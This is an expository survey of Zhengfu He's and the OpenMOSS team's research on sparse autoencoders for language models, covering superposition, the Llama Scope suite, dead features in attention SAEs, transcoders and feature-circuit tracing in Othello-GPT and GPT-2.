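# Zhengfu He's views on what sparse autoencoders reveal about language models

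## Zhengfu He's research and the idea behind sparse autoencoders

Zhengfu He is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by breaking down the numbers inside it. Much of this work concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite one of a language model's internal vectors as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of those vectors and ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Zhengfu He belongs to the OpenMOSS team, which Xipeng Qiu leads. OpenMOSS describes itself as a research group under the Shanghai Innovation Institute that works closely with Fudan University. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) credit Zhengfu He with leading the team's interpretability project. The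 earlier publications on the CSAuthors page *Zhengfu He*, from 2022 and 2023, cover other topics, such as prompting methods and a text generator called DiffusionBERT.

The interpretability papers start in February 2024 with *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Zhengfu He, Ge and colleagues (2024) analyzed a small transformer they had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Ge and colleagues applied the approach to the language model GPT-2 that May. Two papers followed in October. One compared transformers with Mamba, a rival architecture. In the other, *Llama Scope*, Zhengfu He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 SAEs for Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B. In April 2025, Zhengfu He, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Lorsa, a sparse replacement for a model's attention layers, in *Towards Understanding the Nature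 of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. A paper from August 2025, now titled *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), traced a common failure of SAE training to the geometry of attention outputs, and one from September 2025 tracked features through a model's pre-training. The news list of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, the team's software package, includes a February 2026 project that combines Lorsa with transcoders, which do the same job for another kind of layer. Neuronpedia, a site for browsing features, hosts the result for the model Qwen3-1.7B. Most recently, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), including Zhengfu He, applied Lorsa and transcoders to the chess network Leela Chess Zero in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*.

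These papers are the source for Zhengfu He's views. No talk, interview or personal essay has come to light that would separate his opinions from his co-authors', so the positions in the papers are treated as shared. Several of the papers have a different first author.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 blocks, each made of an attention layer and an MLP layer. Both layers read from the stream and add their output to it, so the vector at any depth is a sum. For GPT-2, Ge and colleagues write this sum as the token's embedding, plus an embedding of its position, plus the output of every attention and MLP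 layer so far. The word "activation" can mean either the stream or a single layer's contribution to it.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each consists of several heads, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, and each head turns every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the head copies across. In symbols, with $Q$, $K$ and $V$ holding the queries, keys and values of all tokens and $d_h$ the width of the head (128 in this model),

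$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad Z = AV.$$

The softmax turns each row of matches into positive weights that sum to one. A final matrix maps $Z$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. One well-known type of head is the induction head. If "Harry Potter" has occurred earlier in a text, it helps the model predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again.

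MLP layers process each token separately. They multiply its vector by a matrix to get a wider row of hidden units, called neurons. They then apply a non-linear function to each neuron and multiply the result by a second matrix to return to the original width.

Interpretation would be fairly easy if each neuron and each attention head did one recognisable job, but most do not. The Lorsa paper cites earlier research that found a neuron that responded to both academic citations and Korean text, and "successor" heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also help with acronyms. One attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them.

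### Superposition

Ge and colleagues attribute most of this muddle to superposition. Under this hypothesis, the model uses features that each represent a single concept, but these features don't align with its neurons and outnumber the dimensions of the activation space. Llama Scope breaks the hypothesis into four properties.

*Decomposability* means an activation is a combination of independent, interpretable features. *Linearity* means each feature is a direction that represents a concept, and the activation's length along that direction indicates how strongly the concept is present. The standard example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". *Sparsity* means only a few features are active at a time, which is plausible for text because most passages have nothing to do with most concepts. *Overcompleteness*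 means there are more features than dimensions.

An overcomplete set of features must overlap, because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. Reading off one feature therefore picks up a little of the others. But the overlaps can be small. Llama Scope reports that among 32,768 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, eight for every dimension, the closest pair had a cosine similarity of 0.09, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. A model could tolerate interference of that size from a handful of active features, but not from thousands active together, because the small errors would add up.

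### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE tries to undo superposition. Let $x$ be an activation with $D$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $F$ features, with $F$ larger than $D$. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}x + b^{enc}).$$

Each row of $W^{enc}$ measures how far $x$ points in one particular direction, the bias $b^{enc}$ shifts the result up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

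$$\hat{x} = W^{dec}f(x) + b^{dec}.$$

Each column of $W^{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of directions, plus a constant. Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small. In the form that Ge and colleagues use, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} |f_i(x)|.$$

The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The other term penalises the sum of the feature activations, and $\lambda$ determines how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. The sum stands in for the number of active features, which changes only in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. However, the SAE could reduce this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder column. A common remedy is to fix the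 length of each column at one.

An SAE's training loss does not specify any concepts. Older probing methods look for a direction that matches a label the researcher has already chosen, such as whether a statement is true, and Ge and colleagues point out that this can miss features nobody expected. With an SAE, a person or another language model labels a feature after training by reading the passages on which it is most active and trying to describe what they share. Llama Scope calls this the encoder view. In its decoder view, one compares the features' directions to see which lie close together.

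### Three directions in a plane

The smallest example of superposition fits on paper. Take a plane, which has two dimensions, and three features with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,\,0), \qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

These three directions are both the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder, and there is no bias. Each direction has length one, and the dot product of any two is −0.5, so each feature produces a negative value for the other two.

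| Input | Before ReLU | Activations | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2d_1$ | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | $2d_1$, exact |
| $d_1+d_2$ | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | half of the input |
| $d_1+d_2+d_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | nothing |

With one feature active, the interference is all negative and ReLU removes it, so the SAE recovers the input perfectly even though three features share two dimensions. With two active, each subtracts half a unit from the other, so the SAE identifies the right pair but halves their strength. With all three active, the directions cancel and the input is the zero vector, the same as if no feature were present, so no encoder could distinguish the two cases. The hypothesis needs sparsity because overcomplete storage works only when few features are active together.

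The example also shows why the penalty is needed. Because the three directions sum to zero, the vector $2d_1$ can also be written as $3d_1+d_2+d_3$. Both versions rebuild the input exactly, but their activations add up to 2 and 5, so the penalty favours the version with one feature. The penalty also lowers that feature's activation. If the activation is $a$, the loss on this input is $(2-a)^2+\lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 2-\lambda/2$, so an SAE that minimised this loss would slightly underestimate the feature's activation.

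Features interfere with each other less in real activation spaces than in this plane. Real spaces have thousands of dimensions to spread the features over, and an overlap of 0.09 causes much less interference than one of −0.5.

### How firmly the authors hold the hypothesis

In their Othello paper of February 2024, Zhengfu He and colleagues wrote confidently that, under a sparsity constraint, the dictionary is "forced to find the fundamental features implicitly contained in the representation". Llama Scope qualified this in October. It called superposition "a valuable framework" for how networks represent individual features, but in the same sentence acknowledged modifications and counterexamples, with one citation for each.

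The counterexample comes from Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, encoded the token at each position in the size of a vector rather than its direction. They compare the result to an onion with layers at different scales, where any single direction cuts through several layers. An SAE of the kind described above would misread such a code because it assumes that size means strength. Networks with 128 or more units did learn to store each position in its own linear subspace, although the researchers found these networks compatible with onion-like mechanisms too. The result refutes the claim that networks must store everything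 linearly, but it is weak evidence about large language models, which are transformers and far bigger.

Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that take up more than one dimension, including circles on which the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as counting forward from a given weekday. In their paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they kept the superposition hypothesis but proposed a version that includes multi-dimensional features.

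*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday case and concludes that the days form separate spokes, one for each day, rather than a continuous ring. One of its analyses starts from 32,799 passages of web text that end in a weekday. It makes seven versions of each passage, one for every day, and subtracts the average of their representations to remove any shift caused by the surrounding text. This tests whether points that seem to lie between two days are positions on a ring or single days shifted by their context. If the paper's conclusion holds up, weekdays are a weaker exception to the one-direction-per-concept picture than they first appeared.

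Zhengfu He's later work on Lorsa keeps that picture, at least as a design choice. He and his co-authors assume that features in the residual stream are one-dimensional, and they give each replacement head a single direction to write along. They do not extend this to the queries and keys, where narrower versions performed significantly worse, and they suggest that this part of attention may be multi-dimensional.

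The most careful statement, also one of the latest, is in the February 2026 version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, including Zhengfu He. They list the model sizes, architectures and kinds of data on which dictionary methods have worked, and take this as a sign that the methods are effective in practice. But they add that such applications "do not constitute direct hypothesis tests of the superposition hypothesis", and call the hypothesis a matter of active debate, citing Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. The 2024 and 2026 papers have different first authors, which may partly explain the change in tone.

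The concession is correct, as the days of the week illustrate. Suppose a model placed the seven days evenly around a circle and calculated with the angle. Neighbouring days would be about 51 degrees apart, so an encoder row pointing at Monday would respond to Tuesday 0.62 times as strongly as to Monday. A bias of that size would reduce the response to every day except Monday to zero, and larger encoder weights would restore the strength of the response to Monday. The SAE would then have seven features, each active on only one day, and a perfect reconstruction. It could produce the same seven features if the model stored the days as seven unrelated directions. Since the features fit both accounts, choosing between them requires intervening on the model's activations and checking whether its answers change as they would if it used a circle.

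## Training sparse autoencoders on an 8-billion-parameter model

Intervening on a model's features at a given layer requires an SAE trained on that layer, and in 2024 few researchers could afford to train one on a large model. Anthropic and OpenAI had built SAEs with millions of features, but each covered only one layer of a proprietary model. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covered every layer of two open models. In October 2024, Llama Scope covered every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and Zhengfu He and colleagues released the SAE weights so that other groups would not have to repeat the training.

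The 256 SAEs cover four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, with two dictionary sizes at each position. Three of the positions are the residual stream after the block, the attention layer's output and the MLP layer's output. The SAEs at the fourth position are transcoders, which predict the MLP layer's output from its input. The dictionaries have 32,768 (32K) or 131,072 (128K) features, 8 or 32 times the width of the residual stream.

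Storage is a large part of the cost of training an SAE. A token of text takes up two bytes, but its activation at one position takes up about 8,000. Industrial labs save activations to disk in advance. For a model of this size, that requires about two terabytes and fast drives. The Fudan team generated activations during training and discarded them after use, so a single A100 GPU was enough to train an SAE. But with this method, the language model must produce the same activations again for each dictionary size.

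### Fifty features per token

Most of the suite's design comes from the Top-K SAE, which OpenAI researchers had published that June. Its encoder computes every feature's activation, keeps the K largest (K = 50 in Llama Scope) and sets the rest to zero. Since this guarantees sparsity, the loss is the reconstruction error alone, with no penalty on the sum of the activations. Such a penalty rewards smaller activations and so leads the SAE to underestimate them.

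Zhengfu He and his co-authors changed the recipe in three places. One change concerns how the SAE ranks its features. Since an SAE can trade smaller activations for longer decoder columns, ranking by activation alone would be arbitrary. The original method resets every column to length one after each training step. Llama Scope lets the lengths vary and ranks features by the product

$$s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}_{i,:}\,x + b^{enc}_i)\cdot \|W^{dec}_{:,i}\|_2 .$$

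Zhengfu He and co-authors conjecture that the older procedure adds noise to the optimiser. In their comparison, autoencoders trained with it explained at least 0.05 less of the variance. But they suspected bugs in their implementation of it and left the matter for later, so the benefit of replacing it is unproven.

They also lowered K gradually, from 4,096 to 50 over the first tenth of training. With K fixed at 50, many features stayed inactive until about a third of the way through training. Both versions ended at the same reconstruction error, so the gradual schedule saves time without improving the final result.

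After training, Zhengfu He and his coauthors replaced the Top-K rule with a fixed threshold, set so that an average token has 50 active features. Under Top-K, a feature can be cut off because 50 others are stronger on that token. With a threshold, whether a feature is active depends only on its own activation, so a token that carries more information can have more active features. The conversion barely changed sparsity or reconstruction error.

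The team used 50 million tokens of unseen text to compare Top-K SAEs with ordinary ones trained with a penalty. They measured explained variance, $1-\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2/\|x\|_2^2$, and Delta LM loss, the rise in the language model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. In the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23, Top-K reduced L0 from about 150 to 50 while matching or improving both measures. The 128K dictionaries also reconstructed better than the 32K ones at the same L0.

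The replacement still makes the model noticeably worse at predicting text. With the 128K SAE in the residual stream at layer 15, the model's loss rises by 0.162. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between) rises by about 18%.

### Readability and unfamiliar text

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning understandable features, so Zhengfu He and colleagues tested how interpretable the features were. They drew 128 random features from each of six residual-stream SAEs, one Top-K and one ordinary SAE at each of the three layers. For each of the 768 features, GPT-4o read the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, described the feature and scored it from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). Scores did not differ significantly between the two types of SAE. The researchers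 then inspected some of the features themselves and judged about 10% uninterpretable. They did not try to distinguish between scores of 2 to 5, which they found hard to tell apart.

The test excludes weak activations, so a feature could still score 5 if it responded to one concept at its peak and a jumble of concepts at lower activations. This also makes the comparison between the two designs less informative, since Top-K removes weak activations. All 768 features came from the residual stream and the smaller dictionary size, so the scores don't cover the attention SAEs, which later proved the most troublesome.

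The SAEs worked fairly well on text unlike their training data. They were trained on documents of at most 1,024 tokens. On 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. The team also applied the residual-stream SAEs to the instruction-tuned version of Llama, using about 4,000 real chat histories, and saw no significant deterioration except at the final layer. At layer 15, the loss rose by 0.090, compared with 0.162 in the base model. The team cautions against reading this as a better fit, since predicting chat text may be less sensitive to small errors in the activations.

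### Does a wider dictionary find new concepts?

When a dictionary grows, several narrower features often replace one broad feature, which is known as feature splitting. Better reconstruction does not show whether the larger dictionary has found anything new or only added entries for frequent combinations of features that the smaller one already had. Llama Scope acknowledges the second possibility and offers a case study as a counterexample.

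Zhengfu He and his co-authors started from a layer-15 feature for historical events that harmed humanity and collected its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity: six from each of two 32K SAEs, one ordinary and one Top-K, and 24 from the 128K Top-K SAE. All 36 features concerned wars, pandemics, financial crises and similar events. One feature in the 128K SAE responded only to Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller SAEs was a general feature for historical movements. They concluded that wider SAEs can learn "entirely new features, not just frequent compositions of existing ones".

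To show that such neighbours are really related, they worked out how similar random directions would be. Among $F$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, the chance that any pair has a cosine similarity above

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{12\ln F}{D}}$$

is only about $2/F$. For 32,768 features in 4,096 dimensions, $\ln F$ is about 10.4, which gives 0.174. For the larger dictionary the threshold is 0.186. The lowest similarity among the 36 features was 0.28, so chance is a poor explanation for the cluster.

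That calculation supports the claim that the features are related, but it can't show that the Brexit feature is new. If anything, a high similarity to older features means it could be partly made of them. The paper also states that the wider SAE's features are not merely linear combinations of the narrower one's. Taken literally, this is almost certainly false, because 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions can normally be combined to produce any vector. The useful question is whether a handful of the narrower SAE's features would be enough to produce one of the wider SAE's.

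Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) had already given a reason for suspicion in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Their data contained two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes, and each example combined one feature from each set. A tiny model learned to store the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of another. SAEs trained on its activations mostly found the diagonals, which stand for pairs such as "red circle".

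The penalty favours the diagonals because their activations have a smaller sum on average. If the two features in an example have strengths $a$ and $b$, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dictionary of the four true directions rebuilds the example exactly with activations that sum to $a+b$, which averages 1. A dictionary of the four diagonals also rebuilds it exactly, but its activations sum to $\sqrt2\max(a,b)$, which averages about 0.94.

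If 75% of the examples contain only one feature, the average penalty becomes about 0.63 for the true directions and 0.77 for the diagonals, so it favours the true features. Yet when Anders and colleagues ran this version, some SAEs still learned pairs. Training can evidently produce composed features even when the objective favours the true ones.

This toy model is an extreme case. With $n$ colours and $n$ shapes, there are $n^2$ pairs but only $2n$ features, so each pair becomes rarer as $n$ grows. The researchers expected SAEs to recover the true features when $n$ is very large, but were less sure about two features that nearly always occur together. Llama Scope's SAEs have no penalty on the sum of activations, but limiting them to 50 active features creates a similar incentive, because using one feature for a common pair leaves room for another.

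Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on real language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of indivisible features. In one experiment, called stitching, they added a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice.

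In GPT-2, features in the larger dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction if their similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one were below this threshold. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. These results support Zhengfu He's claim that wider dictionaries pick up missing information, and they cover far more cases than Llama Scope does.

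The other experiment goes against the idea that such features are basic. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had only 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

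The decompositions are incomplete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The unexplained variance could include information specific to Einstein, beyond his being a famous German scientist. The study also covered only two models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and no very large SAEs. Even so, it shows that a feature missing from a smaller dictionary can still be largely a combination of simpler parts.

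Brexit may well be such a case. A feature for it could combine directions for Britain, the European Union and referendums, much as the Einstein feature combines its parts. The case study shows that one wide SAE at one layer has a separate feature for a topic that the narrower SAEs covered only in general terms. It can't show how often this happens, because the authors explored only the neighbourhood of one feature they had chosen. Adding the Brexit feature to the 32K SAE and measuring the error on texts about Brexit would test whether it carries new information, and a meta-SAE could be used to check whether it can be decomposed.

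### Dead features

In October 2024, Zhengfu He and colleagues used no special remedy for dead features, which never activate and so make a large dictionary less useful, because these were "rarely an issue in our SAEs". They aimed to have about 10% of features inactive over 100,000 tokens. But in April 2025, the Lorsa paper reported that, even after an extensive search for better training settings, most features in attention SAEs were inactive, and that Lorsa had the same problem. SAEs of the same size for MLP outputs and the residual stream had few dead features if properly configured. The team asked what was different about the space of attention outputs.

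Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, proposed an answer that August. They found that attention outputs occupy much less of the available space than other activations do. The February 2026 revision measures this with the effective rank. One arranges many activations in a matrix, subtracts their mean and computes the singular values $\sigma_i$, which indicate how far the data spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

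$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 4, since the data are spread equally across all four directions. Values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.56, because one of the four directions dominates.

By this measure, attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B use about 60% of the 4,096 dimensions, while MLP outputs and the residual stream use about 90%. The 32 attention heads write to 128 dimensions each, which would be just enough to fill the space if they never overlapped, but Wang and colleagues find that they overlap heavily. The residual stream does not always use more dimensions than attention outputs. In the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, on computer code, Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of 2,410 for attention outputs and 2,000 for the residual stream.

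They then counted dead features in the Llama Scope SAEs and found more of them where the activations had fewer effective dimensions. They classed a feature as dead only if it failed to activate over 10 million tokens, whereas the earlier standard was 100,000. A longer sample gives rare features more chances to activate, so it should lower the count and can't explain why the problem now looked worse. A more likely explanation is that the activation frequencies plotted in the Llama Scope paper all came from residual-stream SAEs.

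For a more systematic comparison, Wang and colleagues trained new SAEs on Llama. These are the shares of dead features in dictionaries of 32,768:

| Activation | Effective rank | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 15, attention | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 23, attention | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 7, residual | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
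| Layer 15, residual | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, residual | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At every layer and sparsity level, the attention SAE has more dead features than the residual one. But effective rank predicts much less within each group, so something else must matter too. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same rank, yet at L0 = 32 nearly half the features are dead in one SAE and almost none in the other. Attention output has a higher rank at layer 23 than at layer 15, but the layer 23 SAE has more dead features at the two higher L0 values.

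The proposed explanation is that an SAE's features normally start training in random directions, so each one points partly along dimensions where attention outputs barely vary. Such a feature tends to activate weakly and not be among the top K selected. A feature that is never selected receives no gradient, so it may never move to a better direction.

Active Subspace Initialization finds the 768 directions along which the activations vary most and projects every random decoder column onto the space they span. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. Training then proceeds as usual, and features can leave the subspace. In an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 15's attention output, this reduced the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4. The reconstruction error fell by only 5%, so the revived half of the dictionary contributed fairly little. In a small blinded rating, the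 features were about as readable as those of an ordinary Top-K SAE, with 8 out of 50 showing no discernible pattern in each.

The larger headline drop in dead features, from 87% to below 1%, is for SAEs with about a million features. At that size, initialization alone still left many features dead, more than the standard remedy of adding a loss term to revive them. The team also had to switch to SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a feature's parameters and momentum only when the feature is active. With ordinary Adam, momentum that has gone stale while a feature was inactive can cause a badly sized update when the feature activates, and may leave it permanently dead.

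Starting in a random subspace of the same size made training worse, so the choice of directions matters. This is better evidence that low rank is the cause than the correlation alone. But the method works with anywhere from 256 to 2,048 starting dimensions, all below the effective rank of about 2,500. Avoiding the nearly empty dimensions may therefore be only part of the benefit, and the rest may come from starting in the directions of greatest variation.

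The paper's wording has also become more cautious. The 2025 version called low rank a "fundamental cause" of dead features. The February 2026 revision still calls it a key cause in its conclusion, but its discussion leaves the causal mechanism unresolved and suggests optimisation dynamics or competition between features as possibilities. The abstract of the published version calls it "a key factor".

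The remedy also conflicts with the team's earlier advice, since it failed when Wang and colleagues combined it with Llama Scope's gradual lowering of K. They saw the same weakness in another type of SAE that starts with many active features, where the feature directions drifted out of the active subspace before the SAE became sparse. For such schedules, they recommend training first on activations compressed to their main dimensions, then returning to the full space once L0 is low enough.

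## From features to circuits

An SAE turns each activation into a short list of active features. The list alone doesn't explain how the model works, because it leaves out what activated each feature and what the feature does in later layers. Zhengfu He's papers try to explain both by joining features into circuits, groups of connected features that together produce a behaviour.

### Tracing features in Othello-GPT

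In Othello, a move flips any opposing pieces that lie in a straight line between the new piece and another of the player's own. For the February 2024 paper, Zhengfu He and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to predict legal moves from the moves so far. This kind of model, called Othello-GPT, learns the rules but no tactics, and earlier probing studies had shown that it keeps track of the board. The paper's dictionaries recovered every type of feature that the probes had found, such as "this square holds my own piece" and "this move is legal".

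Before connecting features, the team had to choose which activations to decompose. Using a separate dictionary at each depth of the residual stream would make it impossible to find what a layer added by subtracting one list of features from the next. A single shared dictionary would have to handle activations that change with depth. Dictionaries for the MLP neurons would need about 4 to 16 times as many parameters, and might pick up patterns that the layer's output matrix cancels out. The team therefore decomposed everything that writes to the residual stream: the token embedding and the output of each attention and MLP layer. Since the stream is the sum of these, each layer's input is a sum of earlier features, plus the position embedding and some reconstruction error.

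This makes it possible to divide up a feature's activation. Suppose an earlier feature with direction $d_k$ has activation $f_k$ on token $j$, and an attention head $h$ gives that token the weight $A^h_{ij}$ when it computes its output for token $i$. Let $W^h_{OV}$ be the product of the head's value and output matrices, and let $w$ be the encoder row of a feature in the attention layer's output. The earlier feature then contributes

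$$A^h_{ij}\, f_k\,\big(w\,W^h_{OV}\,d_k\big)$$

to the later one. Adding up these terms over all earlier features, tokens and heads gives the later feature's value before ReLU, apart from constants and errors. The attention scores that precede the softmax can be divided up too. Each score multiplies one token's vector by another's, so it splits into one term for every pair of features.

MLP layers don't split this neatly, because whether a neuron is active depends on all the inputs together. The paper's approximation applies to activation functions of the form $u\,\sigma(u)$. For ReLU, $\sigma(u)$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. The approximation fixes these gates at their values for the current input $x$, so the contribution becomes

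$$w\,W_{out}\big[(W_{in}\,f_k d_k)\odot\sigma(W_{in}x)\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron.

With these tools, Zhengfu He and colleagues traced a feature that registers a newly flipped piece. Its three largest contributors came from the first attention layer, one for each of three consecutive moves that had placed pieces in a line. The MLP layer appeared to combine them as an AND gate, since a piece flips only if all three squares have the right colours. Other circuits were less tidy, and in one of them the top three contributors supplied only a small part of the activation, while most of the rest came from features with the same or nearly the same meaning. Even this small model had about 1,000 active features in each token's residual stream.

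The usual way to test such a connection is patching, which replaces a feature's activation with another value, such as zero, and measures the effect. The team took the three most active features in each of the six MLP layers on each of ten random games, 180 features in all, and used both methods to list the five largest contributors to each feature. The overlap, meaning the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged 0.68, which is about the overlap between two lists of five that share four features.

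That is decent agreement, but the comparison used direct patching, which recomputes only one layer, so it doesn't show that removing a contributor would change the model's move. The paper's table also lists the same order of computation for both methods. The method's claimed advantage over direct patching is that the model never has to process an unnatural activation. Zhengfu He and colleagues wrote that they "do not claim overwhelming superiority" over patching and recommended their method as an efficient alternative.

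They also described where the method fails. Softmax makes each of a token's attention weights depend on all of its attention scores, so explaining one score doesn't explain why it was higher than the others. In MLP layers, the approximation misses any feature that works by switching off a neuron. One example is an OR gate of the form $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the neuron is off, and the method attributes the output of 1 to the constant. Patching also misses the effect of the inputs, because removing either one alone leaves the output at 1.

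### Transcoders and fixed connections

In May 2024, Ge and colleagues removed the MLP approximation by replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder, which has the same structure and loss as their SAEs but is trained to predict the layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input. An earlier feature with activation $f_k$ and direction $d_k$ then contributes $f_k\,(w\cdot d_k)$ to a transcoder feature with encoder row $w$. The connection $w\cdot d_k$ depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every input, unlike the gates in the Othello formula. If the route passes through an attention head, the connection also includes the attention weight and is constant only when attention is held fixed. Ge and colleagues also treat the rescaling by normalisation layers as fixed.

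Because the connections between features are constant, they can be used to make predictions. If one feature was the main cause of another on one text, the first should activate the second again on other texts unless something new suppresses the second. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which came out a month later, also used transcoders to divide circuits into terms that depend on the input and terms that don't.

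A feature in the output of GPT-2 Small's second attention layer shows how such a circuit works. It is active on text inside square brackets, and more strongly when the brackets are nested. Ge and colleagues examined it on the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". A feature for "[" in the first MLP layer has a positive connection to the attention-layer feature, and a feature for "]" has a negative one. A single attention head carries most of both signals. It attends to earlier brackets whatever the current token is, but less to those farther away.

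On the tokens "1" and "2", the "[" feature accounts for 104% and 103% of the in-bracket feature's activation. On "3", after one bracket has closed, it accounts for 314%. For each unit of activation on "3", the "[" feature contributes 3.14 and everything else subtracts 2.14, mostly through the "]" feature. The circuit is a rough counter that adds for each opening bracket and subtracts for each closing one.

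Larger circuits need automatic pruning. The standard method scores each feature by its activation times the gradient of the output, then drops those below a threshold. Suppose feature A contributes 0.6 to feature B, another feature subtracts 0.3, and B passes the remaining 0.3 to the output. With a threshold of 0.5, the standard method drops B but keeps A, even though A affects the output only through B. Hierarchical Attribution, introduced by Ge and colleagues, drops B during the backward pass and stops the gradient there, so A's score falls to zero. On 20 prompts and at 30 thresholds, its circuits consistently recovered more of the model's output than standard circuits of the same size.

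Those prompts came from a well-known test in which GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Earlier work had explained the task in terms of attention heads, without distinguishing this prompt from a version that starts "When John and Mary". Ge and colleagues found that the two versions use the same heads but completely different features. If "Mary" follows "and", the model marks it as the second of two linked names and retrieves it by that role. If "Mary" comes first, the model retrieves it through a feature for the likely main topic. They call this reading non-rigorous, and it rests on one example of each kind. Still, it makes a better case for connecting features than the bracket counter does, because it reveals a difference that was not visible in the circuit of heads.

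Ge and colleagues describe the resulting graph as linear "without approximation". The graph is linear, but the transcoders it uses only approximate GPT-2's MLP layers. They explain 94% of the variance in the first MLP layer's output, but only 73% to 86% in the others. The pruning method starts by deleting all the error terms, since nobody can interpret them, so a circuit can describe the transcoders exactly and still miss something GPT-2 does.

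### Attention superposition

In both papers, Zhengfu He and his co-authors left the attention layers as they were, whose heads often have no single job. They suspect attention superposition, in which one unit of attention behaviour is spread over several heads and one head takes part in several units. In the Othello model, two heads jointly activated one of the three features behind the flipped piece. But in the other attention circuit they examined in that model, a single head accounted for practically all of each contribution.

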